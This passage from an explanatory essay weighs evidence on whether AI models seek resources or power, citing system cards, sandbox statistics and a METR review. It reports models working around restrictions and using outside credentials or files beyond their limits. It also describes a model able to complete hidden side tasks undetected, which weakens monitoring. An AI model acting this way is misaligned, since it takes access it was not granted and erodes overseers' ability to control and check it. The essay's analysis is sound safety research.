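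The rates are far lower in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that monitoring inside the company caught the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Anthropic judged that the model did this to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. These findings fit the simplest interpretation of most of the experiments, that the model takes a forbidden step because it helps with the task.

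That reading supports part of the theory. Access, files and time to finish are useful for many tasks, and models sometimes go beyond their limits to get them without being asked. There is much weaker evidence that models gather resources or preserve themselves to serve a lasting goal of their own. The tests also give models little to gain. Tarsney expects the theory to be most useful for agents that could gain near-absolute power, and a sandbox test that offers something like a spare password can't show what a model would do with such an opportunity.

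### What capability alone predicts

A simple forecast from the earlier sections is that more capable systems will show more of the predicted behaviour, because they are better at noticing and getting what would help them. The Claude models allow some rough comparisons.

| Models compared | Difference in capability | Difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 is more capable | Use of outside credentials or files fell from 39% to 3.1% |
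| Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 81.3% | Use of outside credentials or files was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on almost all cybersecurity tests | Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour in an automated audit |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is the most striking. By the time Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 had solved two open problems in black-hole physics and written a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Someone who forecast its behaviour from its ability, starting from its predecessor's 39%, would have been wrong by a factor of more than twelve.

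All these models come from one company, which also changed their training between versions, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability. A more capable model with Mythos 5's training might well have had a rate above 39%. The figures do show that differences in training, or in how readily a model recognizes a test, can outweigh a large difference in capability. A forecast therefore needs evidence about the particular system. It should also separate how often a system crosses a limit from how much damage it could do by crossing it, since greater capability may increase the damage even if training makes crossings rarer.

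In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

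The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact it but made no redactions. Its reasoning is the opposite of the optimistic reading of the sandbox figures. A low rate in tests is reassuring if it reflects the model's goals. But if the main protection is that models could not yet succeed at anything catastrophic, that reassurance disappears as they improve, even if their goals stay the same.

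Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A month later, the system card for Mythos 5.1 described the model as among the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which the company treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. METR's judgement also predates Mythos 5.2, so it doesn't cover that model's greater abilities or its lower rate of using what was outside the sandbox.
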